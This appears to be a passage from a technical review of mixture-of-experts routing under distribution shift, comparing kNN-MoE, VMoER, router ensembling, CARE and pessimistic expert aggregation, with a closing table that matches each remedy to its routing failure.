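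Misrouting can reverse the mixture's advantage over the dense model. Suppose the two kinds of input are equally common, and a stray signal twice the usual size appears on the other kind's feature, so the router picks the wrong expert. The mixture's error is then 3.72, compared with 2.11 for the dense model. The wrong expert ignores the relevant feature and relies heavily on the misleading one, while the dense model uses both with smaller coefficients. Both models do worse on such inputs than always predicting zero, which would give an error of 1.00. With more than two experts, the dense model also picks up noise from the other features, and Sun and colleagues conclude only that the dense model might do better in some cases.

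They also compared two trained image classifiers, an MoE and a dense model. The two had similar accuracy on clean ImageNet images (84.8% for the MoE and 84.3% for the dense model), but under the strongest noise the MoE scored 59.7% and the dense model 46.6%. However, the MoE was given 384×384 images and the dense model 224×224, so resolution may account for part of the difference.

### Looking up past routing decisions

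One way to change the routing without retraining the model is to keep a memory of routing decisions. In kNN-MoE, which Lyu, Murakami and colleagues (2026) describe in *Routing by Analogy*, the memory comes from a reference set of questions with correct answers. For each token, the program starts from the router's scores in every layer and takes one gradient step on those scores to make the correct token more likely. It stores the adjusted scores together with the vector that the router received. When a new token arrives, the program finds the most similar stored vector and computes

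final scores = (1 − λ) · router's scores + λ · stored scores,

where λ is the similarity, between 0 and 1. A token unlike anything in the memory therefore keeps almost its original routing.

The table gives accuracy over all the questions in six benchmarks. The last column is for fine-tuning with LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to a frozen model.

| Model | Unchanged | Only the router fine-tuned | kNN-MoE | LoRA fine-tuning |
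|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 26.8% | 25.4% | 27.5% | 27.3% |
| GPT-OSS | 43.3% | 40.1% | 43.9% | 43.9% |
| Qwen3 | 52.9% | 52.3% | 53.7% | 56.4% |

kNN-MoE gained 0.6 or 0.7 points on each model, whereas ordinary fine-tuning of the router alone lowered accuracy every time. The gains came mostly from text that the unchanged model found hard to predict. On US medical licensing questions, OLMoE gained 6.3 points on the third with the least predictable text and lost 1.1 points on the third with the most predictable.

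It is less clear that the stored scores record better routes. Like ordinary training, the gradient step uses no information about the outputs of unused experts. Taking 3 or 10 steps instead of one changed accuracy on a medical benchmark by less than 0.1 points. Lyu and colleagues report no run that stores the router's original scores, so the benefit might come from blending in the routing of a similar token, whether or not the scores were adjusted.

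The method also needs labelled examples that resemble the new data, and an engineer could use those to fine-tune the model instead. Building the memory took about a third as long as fine-tuning. With a compressed memory, generating answers took 4% longer and used 9% more GPU memory.

### When the router is unsure

A router's scores also contain information about its uncertainty, which ordinary top-k selection discards. Li and Wicker's probabilistic router, VMoER, uses this information and has two versions. The first replaces the scores with a normal distribution. A small added network predicts a correction to the mean and a covariance matrix, which lets the scores of similar experts vary together. The router draws 35 sets of scores, averages the resulting probabilities and selects the top k experts. The second version predicts a temperature for each token and samples experts from the softened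 probabilities. Both versions need fine-tuning and add a term to the training objective, but every example keeps the same weight.

On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, the first version lowered the ECE from 0.252 to 0.015 for a Granite model, from 0.127 to 0.014 for a Qwen model and from 0.168 to 0.054 for a DeepSeek model. Accuracy fell by at most 0.6 points, and computation rose by about 1%. The main comparison omits ordinary temperature scaling of the model's output, which might achieve some of the same improvement with less computation.

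These calibration figures come from questions like those used for fine-tuning. Li and Wicker also measured whether the router's uncertainty could identify shifted questions. The probabilistic router's score variance was higher for a randomly chosen shifted question than for a familiar one 75% of the time, compared with 65% for the ordinary router's entropy and 50% for guessing. The probabilistic router also changed its experts less when they added noise to the input, but at the highest noise level the overlap between the old and new choices was only 0.61, compared with 0.53 for the ordinary router.

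Averaging several routers is a simpler way to stabilize routing. In *Do Mixture-of-Experts Routers Benefit from Ensembling?*, Veselý and Jitaru (2026) trained up to 32 routers jointly with the experts in small soft mixtures. Extra routers cut validation loss by up to about 10% on three of four tasks, with little gain beyond 16 routers. Veselý and Jitaru judge that the added computation offsets the benefit. The validation data came from the same source as the training data, so the experiments provide little evidence about performance under distribution shift.

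Another option is to use more experts when routing is uncertain. *Spend Experts Where You Are Unsure* (Saliencro, Desai and colleagues, 2026) does this with CARE, a rule for models whose experts are LoRA matrices. CARE adds experts in order of routing weight until their combined weight reaches a threshold. If the threshold is 0.8, a token with weights of 0.7, 0.2 and smaller values gets two experts, while a token with nearly equal weights gets the maximum of eight. If the selected experts' outputs differ greatly, CARE adds up to two more within that maximum. The threshold is set using unlabelled data so that tokens get four experts on average.

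| Rule, averaging four experts | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Always four | 52.8% | 0.175 |
| Random number | 52.1% | 0.171 |
| Combined weight only | 53.7% | 0.203 |
| Full CARE | 53.7% | 0.186 |

CARE was 0.9 points more accurate than fixed routing, but its calibration was slightly worse. On harder or more ambiguous inputs, its accuracy advantage grew to 2.8 points (53.1% against 50.3%). Saliencro and colleagues explain that routing weights are flatter on such inputs, so CARE uses more experts, but they also state that the average number stayed at four. Both can be true only if they reset the threshold for the shifted data, in which case the gain comes from how CARE distributes experts among the tokens.

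CARE cannot correct a router that is confidently wrong unless the few experts it selects disagree. Router uncertainty is also not always a reliable sign of shift. In the traffic-scene mixtures of Pavlitska and colleagues, it was almost the same on familiar and unfamiliar scenes.

### Overriding the router after training

A router trained on data with a shortcut may give more weight to experts that rely on it. Honda, Oka and colleagues (2024), in *Not Eliminate but Aggregate*, therefore discard the router's weights when they expect a shift. Their model has 5 to 15 small classifiers on top of BERT, a language model that encodes the text. During training, a penalty pushes the router to send different inputs to different experts. After training, they combine the experts with either equal weights or a pessimistic rule, which scores each label by the lowest probability any expert gives it and picks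 the label with the highest score.

In the earlier example, three experts give a comment toxicity probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2. Equal weights give 0.5, a tie. The lowest probability is 0.2 for "toxic" and 0.1 for "not toxic", so the pessimistic rule picks "toxic". The rule is less cautious than its name suggests because, with two labels, it always follows the most confident expert. This happens because the lowest probability for one label is one minus the highest probability for the other.

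The main tests concern a shortcut based on shared words. In MultiNLI, sentences with many words in common often follow from one another, and in QQP, a set of question pairs, they often have the same meaning. HANS and PAWS are test sets in which this pattern fails. The table gives accuracy with settings chosen without shifted data.

| Method | MultiNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 84.4% | 55.2% | 91.5% | 36.7% |
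| Mixture with its router | 84.4% | 59.4% | 91.4% | 34.9% |
| Mixture, equal weights | 83.0% | 63.6% | 89.1% | 47.0% |
| Mixture, pessimistic rule | 81.0% | 67.2% | 83.8% | 55.7% |
| JTT | 80.7% | 57.3% | 89.4% | 36.0% |
| Group DRO, classes as groups | 84.3% | 57.7% | 91.6% | 34.6% |

The pessimistic rule beat BERT by 12 points on HANS and 19 on PAWS, while JTT and Group DRO barely helped. The best reweighting method in the comparison reached 63.7% on HANS but only 31.0% on PAWS. The pessimistic rule's 55.7% on PAWS is still only slightly better than random guessing, and its results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 8.5 points. On a fact-checking task where the class proportions also shifted, Group DRO did about as well as equal expert weights.

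The pessimistic rule lowered accuracy on ordinary data by 3.4 points on MultiNLI and 7.6 on QQP compared with the same mixture's router. An engineer can avoid this loss by using the rule only when the data have shifted. Honda and colleagues found that the similarity of routing weights across a batch changed sharply on HANS and PAWS, so such a change could serve as the trigger for the rule. On the fact-checking data, however, the change was small and in the opposite direction, and they offer no general threshold.

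The gain also depends on how the mixture is trained. Without the routing penalty, the pessimistic rule reached 60.7% on HANS instead of 67.2%. Combining the experts differently can help only if they rely on different features.

### A change in routing is not proof of a routing error

When a model treats a subgroup badly and also routes it differently, the router may not be at fault. Lee and Choi (2026) show why in *Routing Sensitivity Without Controllability*. They gave five MoE language models pairs of prompts, such as "The doctor carefully examined the patient" and the same sentence with "female doctor". The demographic words changed the routing in all five models.

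They then tried to reduce stereotyping by adjusting the routing. They computed a sensitivity score for each expert, based mainly on how much demographic words changed that expert's use, and subtracted a multiple of it from the router's score for the expert. They measured the effect on CrowS-Pairs, which tests how often a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to a matched alternative (ideally 50% of the time).

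Steering barely changed the preference for stereotypes in three models, and the 2.0-point reduction in a fourth was not statistically significant. In OLMoE, the preference fell by 4.4 points from 67.9%, but the score on TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, also fell, by 6.3 points from 25.0%. The text generated by these last two models did not improve significantly.

Controls on OLMoE suggest that disturbing many experts weakens the preference, whichever experts they are. Random penalties lowered the preference by 5.3 points and the TruthfulQA score by 2.7. Reversing the sensitivity scores, so that the least sensitive experts got the largest penalties, lowered the preference by 6.7 points and the TruthfulQA score by only 1.3.

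Lee and Choi also switched off groups of ten experts. Removing the most sensitive ten lowered the stereotype preference by 8.6 points and TruthfulQA accuracy by 6.3, while removing the least sensitive ten lowered them by 1.6 and 0.3. They conclude that the sensitive experts also hold much of the model's general knowledge. The steering used the same penalties for every token, so a method that adapts to each token might do better. Still, finding that routing changes with the group is weak evidence that rerouting the group would help.

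### Matching the remedy to the failure

The right remedy depends on whether some expert could handle the input. If none can, better routing won't help, and the experts need more training on such inputs. Reweighting can make those inputs count more in training, but it can't add information missing from the data. If a competent expert exists but the router doesn't select it, changing the routing is more direct than reweighting.

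These cases are hard to tell apart. If four experts each guess independently on a yes-or-no question, at least one will be right about 94% of the time, so finding a correct expert in hindsight does not prove that any expert is competent. Rare subgroups may also have both problems, because the experts and the router have seen few examples of them.

| Remedy | What it needs | Extra cost in use | Failure it can address |
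|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting examples | Full training, and group labels for the best results | None | Experts that learned too little from some examples |
| Training a router on sampled routes | Correct solutions and a retrained final router | None | A better route that the router can learn to recognise |
| kNN-MoE | Labelled examples similar to the new data | 4% more time, 9% more memory | Bad routing on inputs like those in the memory |
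| VMoER | Labelled data and fine-tuning | About 1% more computation | Unstable routing and overconfidence |
| CARE | LoRA experts and unlabelled data for the threshold | No more experts on average | Too few experts on uncertain tokens |
| Pessimistic rule | A mixture trained with a routing penalty | Very little | A router that favours experts relying on a shortcut |

None of the routing remedies in the table guarantees worst-group performance. Most of them also do not address the miscalibration that a shift in routing configurations can cause under soft routing.

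Some methods combine rerouting with reweighting. The router update of Yoon and colleagues trains only on hard tokens and gives more weight to those where another route would reduce the loss most. A token that is equally hard under every route gets no weight, whereas an exponential tilt would give it more. This weighting resembles the reducible loss of Mindermann and colleagues, with the best sampled route in place of a held-out model, although chance can make that route look better than it is. Yoon and colleagues don't report a version of their update that weights all tokens equally, so how much rerouting and reweighting each contribute is unknown. *Distributionally-Robust Gradient Routing* goes further by training the router to minimize the worst-case loss.
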